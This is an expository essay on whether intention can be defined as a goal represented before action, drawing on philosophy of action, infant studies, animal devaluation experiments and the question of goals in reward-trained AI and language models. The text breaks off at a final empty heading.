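# Intention as a goal represented before action, in people and in AI systems

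## What an intention is, and the definition in four parts

To intend something is to be settled on bringing it about. Psychologists often define an intention more specifically, as a representation of a goal that an agent holds before acting and that the behaviour then carries out. Lancaster University's *Intentionality*, a short reference entry on child development, describes the core of the idea as a "mental representation of a goal to be attained" and distinguishes it from awareness that one's behaviour has effects. Apart from the word "mental", nothing in this wording restricts it to people, so it makes sense to ask whether a route-planning program or a language model also meets the definition.

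### A glass of water

Someone working at a desk gets up, walks to the kitchen and fills a glass. Suppose she intended to get some water. Several other things were probably true of her at the same time, and people tend not to distinguish them in everyday talk.

She wanted water, but she may also have wanted coffee, and wanted to stay put and finish her paragraph. A person can want all of these at once, but intending is more selective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports Michael Bratman's influential view that even a person's strongest desire is not yet an intention, since it need not involve a commitment to act. She could sit there for ten minutes, wanting water more than anything else, and still not have decided to get it.

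She also believed that the kitchen has a tap, which is just information, and that she would soon be in the kitchen. The second belief is harder to distinguish from her intention because "I'm going to get some water" seems to express both. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished the two by how a speaker justifies them. A speaker justifies a forecast with evidence ("I always end up in there around four") and an intention with a reason for acting ("I'm thirsty"). Some philosophers, however, hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, partly because "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd.

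Motive is a wider notion than intention, as Anscombe noted, because some motives concern the past. A man who kills out of revenge acts because of something that has already happened. If the woman fetched the water for a visitor who once did her a favour, she intended the visitor to have a drink, and her motive was gratitude.

The goal is the outcome itself, here a full glass. She can represent that outcome without intending it, for instance when she remembers yesterday's glass or hears that her neighbour is thirsty. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean that a mental state is about something, so her belief about the tap has intentionality as much as her intention does. Psychologists often use the word to mean having intentions, as the Lancaster entry does in its title, and this usage has caused some confusion.

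### Three uses of the word

English speakers use "intention" and related words in three ways. A person can have an intention for the future (she intends to get water after this paragraph), act with an intention (she stands up with the intention of getting water), or do something intentionally (she fills the glass on purpose, but knocks over the pepper by accident).

The three uses often mean nearly the same thing. The philosopher Richard Holton quotes Anscombe's case of someone going upstairs who, when asked why, can reply that he is going to fetch his camera, that he is fetching it, or that he is climbing the stairs in order to fetch it. Philosophers disagree about which use explains the others. In 1963 Donald Davidson started from the intention with which someone acts, and denied that this phrase names a state. On his account, mentioning the woman's intention is a way of redescribing her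 standing up in terms of what she wanted and believed. By 1978 he had seen a problem with this account, which is that a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and then there is no action to redescribe.

Most philosophers since then have treated intention as a mental state and used it to explain the other uses. Some followers of Anscombe disagree, including Michael Thompson, who argues that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made. If he is right, the goal-representation definition is fundamentally mistaken, because there is no separate inner state for the behaviour to carry out. But his view has difficulties too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises one that seems serious. If someone who means to walk home by the shortest route takes a wrong turn, her steps still aim at an outcome that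 is now impossible, and it is hard to say what gives them that aim except her intention.

The definition fits intentions for the future best, since the state clearly exists before anything has happened. It fits fairly well the intention with which someone acts, where the goal is the further end. It fits intentional action least well. People wave an arm on purpose without planning to, so philosophers distinguish a prior intention, formed before the action starts, from an intention in action, present while it goes on. And a man paid to pump water into a house, who carries on after learning that the water is poisoned, arguably poisons the inhabitants intentionally although he never intended them harm. (Anscombe, whose example this is, did not count the poisoning as intentional if he was only doing his job and did not care.) Charles (1989), in *Intention*, attributes to common sense the view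 that very young children and some animals act intentionally but lack intentions. So the definition is best read as a theory of intentions, and only indirectly as a theory of intentional action.

### The four conditions

The definition combines four claims:

1. Some inner state of the agent represents something.
2. What the state represents is a goal, an outcome to be brought about.
3. The state is there before the behaviour.
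4. The state produces the behaviour.

Any of these four parts can fail on its own. If dehydration had triggered a fixed routine of walking and swallowing, and nothing in the woman stood for water, there would have been no representation. If she had only had an accurate mental map of the flat, she would have had a representation but no goal. If she had wandered into the kitchen absent-mindedly and thought of a drink when she saw the glass, the goal would have come too late to explain the walk. If she had planned to get water but then run to the kitchen because the smoke alarm went off, the goal would have come before the action but not caused it.

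None of the four conditions requires the person to be settled on the goal. A sudden urge for a biscuit could satisfy all of them if the person thinks of a biscuit as something to get and then reaches for it. Anyone who agrees with Bratman that commitment is essential to intention will find the definition too broad and want to add commitment as a condition.

### When does an infant first intend something?

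Researchers can usually ask adults what they intended, but infants cannot answer, so developmental psychologists have had to decide what behaviour would show that a goal came before the action.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the classic criterion for intention in the 1930s. A baby catches hold of a cord above the cradle, the rattles shake, and the baby pulls again. Piaget called this a circular reaction and saw no intention in it, because the baby repeats an interesting result found by accident and the result is not yet separate from the movement that produces it. But when an infant pulls a rug to get a toy that lies out of reach on it, the infant starts with the end and then looks for a means. "It is this distinction of means and ends which sets intention free," Piaget wrote, in a passage quoted in Mounoud's *Consciousness as a Necessary Transitional Phenomenon in Cognitive Development*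 (1990).

The criterion is a behavioural test for the second and third conditions, goal and timing. If the end stays the same when the means change, it cannot simply be part of one habitual movement. Piaget's account gives less support to the first condition. Mounoud points out that Piaget did not think early intention depended on representation, a word he reserved for a later ability that grows partly out of internalised imitation. He tied intention to consciousness instead. He placed the change in the fourth of six stages, towards the end of the first year, but repeatedly said that the placing was partly arbitrary. Later experiments have moved it earlier. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (2019), a review, lists early signs of means-end behaviour at five to six months and cloth-pulling to reach an object at seven. It also lists a study in which some infants well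 into their second year still failed to pick the right string to get a toy.

The American psychologist Michael Lewis (1990), in *The Development of Intentionality and the Role of Consciousness*, thought the whole approach mistaken. He argued that varied means do not prove intention, because one could build a machine that tries several responses, checks the result of each and stops when one works. Repetition does not disprove intention either, since he might put his left shoe on first every day because he prefers to. His deeper objection was that Piaget does not explain how a child who starts with no intentions comes to have them. He questioned why intention should be needed to explain behaviour at eight months if similar behaviour can be explained without it at two months.

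Lewis held that every goal-directed system has intentions, including a T-cell (a cell of the immune system) when it moves after a foreign protein and a leaf when it turns to the sun. He ranked intentions in five levels, from reflexes up to intentions the agent is aware of.

Lewis supported this with an experiment on infants aged two, four, six and eight months. A string ran from a cuff on the infant's wrist to a switch, and each pull briefly turned on a picture of a smiling baby and a recording of children singing the *Sesame Street* theme. Control infants got the same amount of picture and song regardless of how they moved their arms. After a two-minute baseline, the infants whose pulls worked learned the link within three minutes. The experimenters then disconnected the string for two minutes. The infants pulled well above their learning-phase rate, and their joyful expressions gave way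 to angry ones. Only the arm with the string moved more. When the string worked again, the anger and extra pulling subsided. Two-month-olds showed the same pattern as eight-month-olds. Lewis reasoned that a habit might have persisted for a while but should not have grown stronger.

Michael Chapman and Mounoud criticised Lewis sharply in commentaries published together. Chapman objected that Lewis had confused intention with intentionality and had stretched the concept to cover reflexes and servomechanisms, which are standard examples of unintentional behaviour. Mounoud complained that Lewis offered no behavioural criteria for intention, and that representations of goals appear only at the third level of his scheme, so the gap Lewis found in Piaget remained under another name. Mounoud seems right about the third level, so by Lewis's own account his leaf fails the first condition of the goal-representation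 definition.

Researchers are still working to explain the burst of pulling, which is a separate issue. *Making the World Behave* (2021), a review, reports computer simulations in which infants' increased movement arises from reward alone, with no representation of cause and effect. In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) accept that reward can explain the rise but argue that it cannot explain the burst after the effect stops. In their simulation, an infant's limbs can set a hanging mobile in motion, and the tendency to move a limb grows with C + αS, where C measures how far moving that limb shifts the distribution of outcomes, S is the surprise at the latest outcome, and α sets the weight of surprise. When the mobile stops responding, surprise jumps and the infant kicks more.

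That would vindicate Lewis against the simple habit theory, but the burst is still weak evidence that a two-month-old has a goal in mind. The simulated infant stores estimates of what happens when it moves, and none of them marks the moving mobile as something to bring about. The measure C is just as sensitive to an action that stops the mobile as to one that starts it. So an agent can produce the burst using only descriptive representations, which represent how things are.

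The burst is also sometimes hard to find. Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, gave 30 infants aged five to six months a toy monkey that repeated their sounds. The infants vocalised more and more while the monkey answered. After the experimenter switched it off, there were signs of a burst, but it was not statistically significant. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, describe infant agency as emerging through a sudden transition in a system that spans baby, brain and environment, which makes the search for one inner state look less promising.

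### Looking inside a network

Researchers must infer infants' inner states from movements, facial expressions and scalp recordings. They can study artificial neural networks more directly, but describing those methods requires a few technical terms.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a twenty-token sentence takes twenty rounds. This procedure allows the network to plan the end of a sentence before starting it, but does not require it to.

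On each round, the input passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns lists of numbers into new lists. These temporary numbers, called activations, change with the input. The network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while the network is in use.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose a network controls a household robot, and researchers want to know whether its activations reveal, before the robot moves, that it will go to the kitchen. They record the activations h before the robot moves in many runs, label each run by where the robot went, and fit a formula such as p = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are fitted numbers and σ converts the result into the probability p that the robot will go to the kitchen. If the probe does well on runs it was not fitted to, the activations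 contain the information before the robot moves, though the network may not use it.

Steering tests the fourth condition, that the state produces the behaviour. Researchers alter the activations, for example by replacing h with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with "kitchen" and α sets the strength of the change, and check whether the robot changes course as predicted. If it does, that is evidence that the condition is met. Neither method settles by itself whether the state is a goal or a forecast. The same difficulty arose with "I'm going to get some water", and it is especially pressing for language models because their training begins with prediction.

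An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, often written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. A policy can be a lookup table or a large network. It can repeatedly lead to the same outcome without any inner state that represents that outcome, as in the simulations where reward alone made the kicking increase.

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a file editor. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is done or the program stops it. Many agents first write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and sometimes a list of steps. When they do, a sentence stating a goal exists before the first tool runs, and it may or may not influence what the agent does.

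## What makes an inner state a representation of a goal

The woman who goes for water believes that the kitchen has a tap, and she intends to fill a glass. If there is no tap, her belief is wrong and she ought to drop it. If the glass is still empty, she has to fill it, but her intention is not wrong. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning which should change to match the other, the mental state or the world.

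In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. If "butter" is on both lists but the bag contains margarine, the shopper has bought the wrong thing and the detective has written the wrong thing. The shopper's list is a directive representation, which can be satisfied or unsatisfied, and the detective's is a descriptive one, which can be true or false. The difference lies in how each man uses his list, so inspecting the lists would not reveal it.

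Direction of fit separates intentions from beliefs and forecasts, but not from desires. The woman's wish for coffee has the same direction of fit as her intention to get water, since the world would have to change to match either one. Some theorists doubt that direction of fit separates intentions even from beliefs. Bayesian brain theories treat both perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between expectations and reality, which leaves little room for a separate kind of state that represents what should happen. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that this could leave important parts of behaviour unexplained, because an animal needs to track which states of the world are valuable as well as which are probable.

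### Reaching an outcome without representing it

A system can reliably produce a result without representing that result as a goal. The heart gets oxygen to the muscles, for example, but nobody thinks it contains a representation of oxygenated muscles.

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and the heating comes on. When the room warms up, the strip bends back. The dial sets the temperature at which this happens, so one could say that it represents 20 degrees as the temperature to be reached. In *For a science of layered mechanisms*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2014) counts this set-point as a true goal because the system acts on the difference between it and the room's temperature. Even if the engineers designed the whole system to save fuel, he counts saving fuel only as a pseudo-goal, because nothing in the system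 represents that aim.

A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the light because a growth hormone collects on its shaded side and the cells there lengthen more. Bending is useful to the plant, which is presumably why plants do it, but the hormone explains the movement without any inner state that represents being in the light.

Habits are harder to classify, because the person or animal can represent goals. Someone moves the kitchen bin to the other side of the room and for weeks still carries teabags to the old corner. Each trip looks purposeful, and the first ones, years ago, probably were. Now the sight of a wet teabag may be enough to trigger the walk without any representation of a goal.

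An observer could predict all three by naming an outcome, and on some views, being predictable in this way is enough to have a goal. The goal-representation definition also requires an inner state that represents the goal before action.

### One outcome by several routes

The philosopher Zina Ward (2026) proposes an extra requirement in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. She starts from William Ramsey's 2007 question about what a state has to do in a physical system to count as a representation. Philosophers had mostly asked this about states that carry information, but Ward asks it about directive states, which shape what a system does. She wants an answer that excludes mere triggers, such as the firing of a motoneuron in the spinal cord, which makes a muscle contract. Describing that firing as a command to contract adds nothing to the causal explanation.

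Saying that a system represents an outcome adds something, she argues, when the system reaches the same outcome under varying conditions. Activity in a monkey's premotor cortex (a brain area involved in preparing movements) can lead to a grasp with different fingers, from different starting positions, and around slippery or awkward objects. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour, or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. A list of movements would leave out what these behaviours have in common, which is a state that can prompt whichever behaviour the circumstances require.

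On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Brain activity that keeps a person upright helps her throw a ball, but it also helps with nearly everything else she does, so it does not represent throwing. The state need not have already produced different behaviours. A monkey that has only ever grasped in one way may still have a state that meets the second condition, provided that the state would have produced a different movement if something had blocked the first.

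The seedling's hormone fails this test, and the walk to the old corner seems to fail it too. The thermostat is a less clear case. Ward says the arms of the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, are not representations, because they can move the valve in only one way. By the same reasoning, and contrary to Castelfranchi, a dial that can only switch a boiler on and off represents nothing. A controller would pass if it used one target temperature to run the boiler, open vents or lower blinds, depending on the weather.

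An obvious objection is that describing behaviours more finely always yields more of them. A heart beating 80 times a minute is doing something different from a heart beating 90 times, so perhaps it has several ways of moving blood after all. Ward gives two replies: that the purposes of the explanation determine which differences count, and that two behaviours are distinct only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as distinct. She admits that neither is fully worked out, and the first has the awkward result that the same neuron could represent something for one research project and nothing for another. Her account also implies that neuroscientists use the word "representation" far too freely, which she counts in its favour.

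Piaget used a similar criterion for infants, looking for an end that stays the same while the means change. Ward instead requires a single inner state that underlies the various means. Meeting this requirement does not make the state an intention, because a craving could work in the same way.

### Testing for a goal by spoiling it

Rats cannot explain why they press a lever, so psychologists have developed an experiment to find out. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine hold that an action is goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. The outcome-devaluation test removes the desire and leaves the belief alone. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe an early version that Adams and Dickinson ran in 1981:

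1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrived regardless of what they did.
2. The experimenters took the lever away. They made the rats ill after eating one kind of pellet, until the rats refused to eat that kind.
3. They put the lever back and counted presses, but delivered no pellets.

Rats that had come to dislike the pellet they used to work for pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free pellet. No food came during the last step, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to a pellet they now disliked. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellet. If pressing were a habit triggered by the lever alone, disliking the pellet should have made no difference.

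A test of whether an action is goal-directed must withhold the food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a study with rats, illness made the animals averse to sugar pellets, but they still pressed a lever as much as healthy controls while no pellets came. Once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the controls. An experimenter who had run only the second test might have mistaken a habit for a goal-directed action.

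The same animal can move from one kind of control to the other. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group spent two days on the final training schedule and the other spent seven. Before each test, the mice had 45 minutes of free access to either the flavour they had worked for or the other flavour, as a control for fullness. They then had ten minutes with the lever but no drink. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for (p < 0.0001). The mice with longer training showed no detectable difference (p = 0.63).

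When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region associated with habits, the mice that had trained longer became sensitive to devaluation again. This suggests that after longer training, mice still know what the lever delivers and how much they currently want it, but no longer use that knowledge when they press. If so, a habit result is better evidence against the fourth condition, that the state produces the behaviour, than against the first, that the animal represents anything.

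The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. The earliest attempts at the test with rats all failed, which Perez and Dickinson attribute to the schedule used. Those rats had learned on interval schedules, where food becomes available after a certain time and pressing faster soon stops producing more food. Rats tend to pass when they are trained on a schedule where each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so that faster pressing always produces more. They still passed in a 1983 experiment that matched the two schedules for reward per press. Perez and Dickinson conclude that animals learn what an action achieves from the correlation between how fast they act and how often the outcome occurs.

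The results of a devaluation test are not always easy to interpret. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water and then made them ill once. The next day the rats cut back on the second action, which came just before the reward, but not on the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness did cut back on the first. They infer that a rat has to taste the reward again to learn that it now dislikes it, and that a simpler conditioned response partly controls the last action before the reward. So an animal can fail the test because it has not yet learned that it dislikes the food, and it can pass on the last action largely because of a conditioned response rather than a represented goal.

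The devaluation test also differs from Ward's criterion in that it keeps the behaviour the same and changes the outcome's value, whereas Ward's criterion keeps the outcome the same and tests whether the behaviour could change. A rat that knew what the lever was for but had no other action available would pass the devaluation test but might fail Ward's criterion.

### Function, expectation and goal

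People can act out of habit and still expect a particular result. A driver who brakes without thinking expects the car to slow down, and would be alarmed if it didn't. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, therefore distinguishes three ways in which behaviour can have a purpose.

A behaviour's function is an effect that has caused the behaviour to persist. Behaviour can serve a function without anyone representing that function. For example, people need food for its protein and vitamins, but very few eat with those in mind, and for most of history nobody could have.

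Braking at a red light is an example of behaviour driven by a learned expectation. The situation triggers both an action and a prediction of its result. If the prediction comes true, the link between situation and action gets stronger. The driver represents the result, but this representation does not select the action.

An agent with a represented goal starts from the outcome, compares it with how things are, and looks for an action that would remove the difference. Castelfranchi borrows an example from Miller, Galanter and Pribram, in which someone compares an image of a nail driven into the wall with the nail as it is, and keeps hammering until they match.

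The middle case shows that representing an outcome before the behaviour is complete is not enough to make that outcome a goal. An overtrained mouse might expect chocolate every time it presses. If the expectation accompanies the press but doesn't cause it, spoiling the chocolate will not stop the mouse, at least until it has pressed and been disappointed.

Castelfranchi also explains how intentions differ from desires, which direction of fit does not. In his view, an intention is a goal that has reached the final stage of processing. The agent has judged that the goal is possible and will not come about by itself, has chosen it over competing goals, and has made it consistent with her other intentions. She believes she can carry it out, or at least try, and has set aside time or other resources for it. His example is someone who decides in February to go to Capri at Easter. Nothing happens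 for weeks, but the decision already restricts what else she can plan. Such goals can come from duties as well as desires.

This list adds the commitment that the four conditions leave out. But it is demanding, and lever-pressing rats probably do not meet it. They may represent goals without having intentions.

### What a reward-trained agent represents

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. The field's vocabulary makes it easy to conclude that reward is the program's goal. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, uses "goal" both for maximising reward and for ordinary accomplishments such as getting to the refrigerator.

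The philosopher Patrick Butlin has examined in detail what such training produces. One of the systems discussed in Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. For each action a in a state s, it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect to follow, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. After each move it shifts the old estimate in the direction of the error

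R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose one move earns 5 points immediately but leads to no more, while another earns nothing but leads to a position where the next move earns 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity each update corrects the whole error. The first time the program collects the 10 points, its estimate for that last move rises to 10. The next time it makes the move that earns nothing, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for that move rises to 9, more than the 5 points from the other move. The program now gives up an immediate reward for a later one, although its estimates are only of expected score and do not specify which position it is heading for.

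If a programmer made the 10-point position worthless, DQN would keep heading for it until enough low scores had reduced its value estimates for the moves that lead there, much as an overtrained mouse keeps pressing. R-Max, another program Butlin describes, would react faster. It keeps one table of which state follows each action and another of the reward in each state, and it looks several steps ahead before choosing. Changing one entry in the reward table could change its next move, so R-Max would pass a devaluation test.

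Even R-Max does not need to represent maximising reward as something to achieve, because maximising is just how it chooses between the outcomes it does represent. Castelfranchi makes the same point about people. They often choose the option with the highest expected value, but they are pursuing love, power or esteem, and maximising is for them a pseudo-goal. He thinks pleasure is also normally a signal from which people learn which outcomes are worth pursuing. Reward plays a similar part in training, and engineers can then fix the policy and run it without further learning from reward. A network may develop representations of particular goals during training, but researchers have to find them by probing and steering the network, because the reward formula does not show what they are.

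Butlin argues that reward-trained systems have goals, but he uses the word in a different sense. A system has a goal, in his sense, if it learned its outputs because of what they contribute to reward over a whole series of interactions. An image classifier has only a function, since its labels don't affect which picture comes next. A language model trained purely to predict text also has only a function, although reinforcement training over multi-step tasks could give it goals. Butlin says this is not an account of having a goal in mind, or of the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. Having a goal in his sense depends on how the system was trained, so a second network trained to copy DQN move for move would have no goals. The goal-representation definition would have to treat the two networks alike if their inner states were the same.

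### Is the object of an intention an action or a state of affairs?

The goals discussed so far have been outcomes, such as a full glass or a room at 20 degrees. But people usually report intentions with a verb, as in "she intends *to get* some water." If a colleague puts a full glass on her desk before she stands up, she has the outcome she wanted but has not done what she intended to do.

Castelfranchi concludes that an intention is always an intention to do something. A man who says he intends that John should go to Naples means that he intends to bring it about that John goes. But Castelfranchi still includes a state of affairs in the intention. He holds that every intention has two layers, an aim (to be in Naples tomorrow) and the actions planned for reaching it (buying a ticket, taking the train). Ward defines outcomes as states of affairs, but her examples include grasping, yawning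 and dancing. She allows the same thing to be an outcome in one explanation and a behaviour in another, and the choice between the two matters little for her purposes.

*The content of intentions* (Pacherie, 2000) examines the theory of the American philosopher John Searle. According to Searle, a prior intention to raise one's arm represents the whole action, which includes an intention in action causing the arm to go up. An intention in action is directed only at the movement. Both kinds refer to their own causal role, so if someone else lifts the arm, the intention remains unsatisfied even though the arm goes up. Several critics replied that this attributes too sophisticated a thought to anyone who scratches an ear. Searle answered that he was describing what it takes to satisfy the intention, and that the agent need not think about causation or have a concept of it.

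If Searle is right, the goal-representation definition gets the content of an intention slightly wrong. It separates the goal from the requirement that the state produce the behaviour, whereas Searle holds that this requirement is part of what the person intends.

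## Whether an intention has to come before the behaviour

Searle distinguished two kinds of intention because he thought one kind could not cover every action. The goal-representation definition uses only one, a state the agent holds before acting. The best argument for this definition is that people can intend to do things they have not yet begun.

### Intending without doing anything

Davidson's example of what he called pure intending was someone who intends to build a squirrel house. This person can have the intention without having deliberated about the squirrel house or consciously decided to build it, and even if he never starts building.

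Davidson then extended the point to actions that have already started. While someone writing the word "action" is on the letter "a", she still has five letters to write, and her attitude to them is hard to distinguish from her attitude to all six just before she started. If her intending was a state before she started, it is presumably still a state while she writes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost every action takes time and so has an early phase, in which the agent has the same relation to the rest of the action as she would to a future one.

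Psychologists also study stored intentions. Someone who decides in the morning to post a letter and remembers on the way home must have kept something in memory. In *The Will*, a short piece on his 2025 book about explaining actions, the philosopher Peter Carruthers notes that psychologists often study such intentions under the name "prospective memory". He argues that cognitive science needs a notion of intention that does not reduce to other mental states.

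All this shows that an intention can exist before any behaviour, but not that it must. Davidson accepted that people often act intentionally without intending anything beforehand.

### Acting without a plan

Searle describes a man who sits in a chair thinking about a philosophical problem, then suddenly gets up and paces. Getting up is an action, unlike a sneeze, but he does not first form an intention to do it. People duck under branches, change gear and wave to friends in the same way.

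Pacherie counts such cases among the main difficulties for the early causal theories of action, which held that a movement is an action if a suitable belief and desire cause it, but she adds that the difficulty arises if the earlier state has to be conscious. The goal-representation definition does not require consciousness, so a defender could say that the man unconsciously represented being on his feet just before he rose. That may be true, but everyday experience gives no reason to believe it, and only brain measurements could settle the matter.

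Searle's solution was to say that every action has an intention in action, but only some actions have a prior intention. When the man paces, his intention in action causes his movements and lasts as long as they do, whether or not he is aware of it. Pacherie describes Searle's prior intention as the initial representation of an action's goal before the action begins, which is almost exactly the definition under examination. If Searle is right, the definition describes prior intentions and leaves out intentions in action, the only kind that every action has.

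One obstacle to widening the definition to cover both kinds of intention is that Searle counts the intention in action as part of the action. When someone raises an arm, this intention comes before the arm goes up, but not before the action of raising it. Whether it precedes "the behaviour" therefore depends on whether that word refers to the arm's movement or to the whole action.

The other obstacle is that Searle's intentions in action are directed only at movements. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, illustrates this with a woman who stands on a kerb and intends to cross the street when the light turns green. Only her prior intention is about crossing. A definition that covered both prior intentions and intentions in action would have to count a leg's moving forward as a goal.

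### Intending as already being under way

Some followers of Anscombe reject the search for a separate state that comes before the behaviour. Anscombe herself saw no sharp difference between the answers "I'm fetching my camera" and "I'm going to fetch my camera" from a man on the stairs. Her followers point out that people can be doing things they never finish. A woman hit by a car as she stepped off the kerb was crossing the road, although she never reached the other side. People also say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has done anything about it.

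On the simplest version of the view, this way of talking is literally true, and Kieran's intention to visit the zoo just is his visiting it, at a very early stage. Thompson and, more recently, Devlin Russell have defended subtler versions, on which someone can intend to do something before he has made enough progress for others to say that he is already doing it.

Defenders of the view have two main arguments. One starts from the fact that people intend *to do* things, as the woman at the desk intended to get water and not just to have it. This is to be expected if intending is being on the way to doing something, since people can only be on the way to doing what can be done. But a theory that treats intention as a mental state can explain the restriction too. If the function of an intention is to guide what it represents, it has to represent something that can be guided, such as an action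 that moves towards completion.

Their other argument is about explanation. "He's breaking eggs because he's making an omelette" seems to imply "He's breaking eggs because he intends to make an omelette." An action can also explain an intention, as in "He intends to buy eggs because he's making an omelette." Thompson's view explains why these forms go together, since on his view they all cite an action in progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nobody has shown that a mental-state theory could not explain this too, and that there are other links to explain. For example, "He's taking an umbrella because it's raining" implies that he believes it is raining. Seeing what this has in common with the omelette case requires relating intentions to beliefs, which is easier if both are mental states.

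Plans that need no preparation are a problem for this view, as is the man who takes a wrong turn while meaning to walk home by the shortest route. Suppose a woman intends to blink at three tomorrow afternoon. George Wilson, who holds a related view, would say that she is at least keeping track of the time or waiting for her opportunity. But she still has the intention at midnight, when she is asleep. If she is on the way to blinking even then, "on the way" seems to mean little more than that she intends to blink.

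People also ordinarily distinguish preparing to do something from beginning to do it. Someone who buys flour and eggs for a cake she means to bake next week has not started baking, but she arguably has once she turns on the oven. The difference may matter in criminal law, which treats preparing a crime differently from attempting it.

Negative and conditional intentions seem to cause the most trouble for Thompson's view. A man can intend not to get run over on his way home, to have either a drink with dinner or a dessert but not both, and to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It is hard to say which action he is now in the middle of. If the radio turns out to be good, he never reads, and it would be strange to say that his reading was in progress all afternoon, even though he did intend to read if nothing was on. Unlike the blink, these cases do not depend on how little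 progress counts as progress, because there is no single action for him to make progress on.

### One intention from decision to completion

If intentions are states that can exist before behaviour, the same state may continue once the behaviour starts, rather than being replaced by a different one. Brian O'Shaughnessy objected to Searle that someone halfway across a street still has an intention about the future, to reach the other side. Searle agreed, and replied that a shrinking remainder of her prior intention continues to produce intentions in action, which produce the leg movements.

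McDowell thinks there is a simpler description. When the light changes and the woman notices, her intention to cross becomes an intention in action. It is about the whole crossing, even as more of the crossing lies behind her. She has to keep track of time to start, and of her progress to go on. She also has to be able to walk, but she need not intend anything about her hips and knees. If she crosses on the spur of the moment, her intention is an intention in action from the start.

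Chiara Brozzo's *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* (2021) develops a similar idea into an argument against all theories with two kinds of intention. Such theories typically assign planning to one kind and carrying out the plan to the other. Some give both kinds the same content, and others make the later kind more detailed.

Suppose first that the earlier and later intentions have the same content. At ten to three, someone intends to raise her arm in ten minutes, and at three she intends to raise it now. Brozzo argues that this is one intention, which she would express differently as time passes. Once she realises that the ten minutes are up, the intention moves her to act. Brozzo compares her to a person who wants to keep an appointment and believes that it is at three. When the time comes he sets off, and we wouldn't suppose that he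 has acquired a second, "executive" desire to make him leave.

Suppose the later intention is more detailed than the earlier one. On Monday a swimmer decides to swim the English Channel at six on Tuesday morning. Her intention cannot expire at six, because without it she would have no reason to keep swimming and would join her friends in the boat. So the intention she formed for the future also sustains the action. Once in the water, she intends to swim breaststroke. That intention keeps her arms moving, but it also helps her plan. It settles which stroke to use, unless she tires early and reconsiders, and it leads to further intentions about how to move her arms. Both intentions guide planning and sustain action, so these functions give no reason to distinguish two kinds of intention.

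On Brozzo's account, a person can have more than one intention at a time. Someone who intends to go to a concert, and then chooses to go by horse-drawn carriage, has two intentions, and if the carriage breaks down she can still go by bus. Someone who intends to go by carriage or not at all has only one. Brozzo arranges a person's intentions in a hierarchy, where the intention to do A lies above the intention to do B if and only if one can do A by doing B. For example, the intention to have something to drink lies above the intention to drink champagne, which lies above the intention to pick up a glass from a passing tray. All of these are intentions of the same kind, and any of them can last from when the person forms it until the action is complete.

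Brozzo leaves open exactly how realising at three o'clock that the time has come gives an old intention the power to start a movement. Someone who believes in two kinds of intention could say that a new one forms at that moment. The comparison with the appointment makes that reply look unnecessary, but it does not refute it.

McDowell and Brozzo also disagree about what the intention is once the action has begun. Brozzo allows the intention to trigger and sustain the action, as causal theories do. McDowell thinks an intention in action is the acting itself, described to bring out its psychological side. He compares a prior intention to a caterpillar and the action to the butterfly it becomes. If he is right, the intention can exist before the behaviour without being a separate thing that produces it, and the definition's fourth condition is mistaken.

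### How much depends on timing

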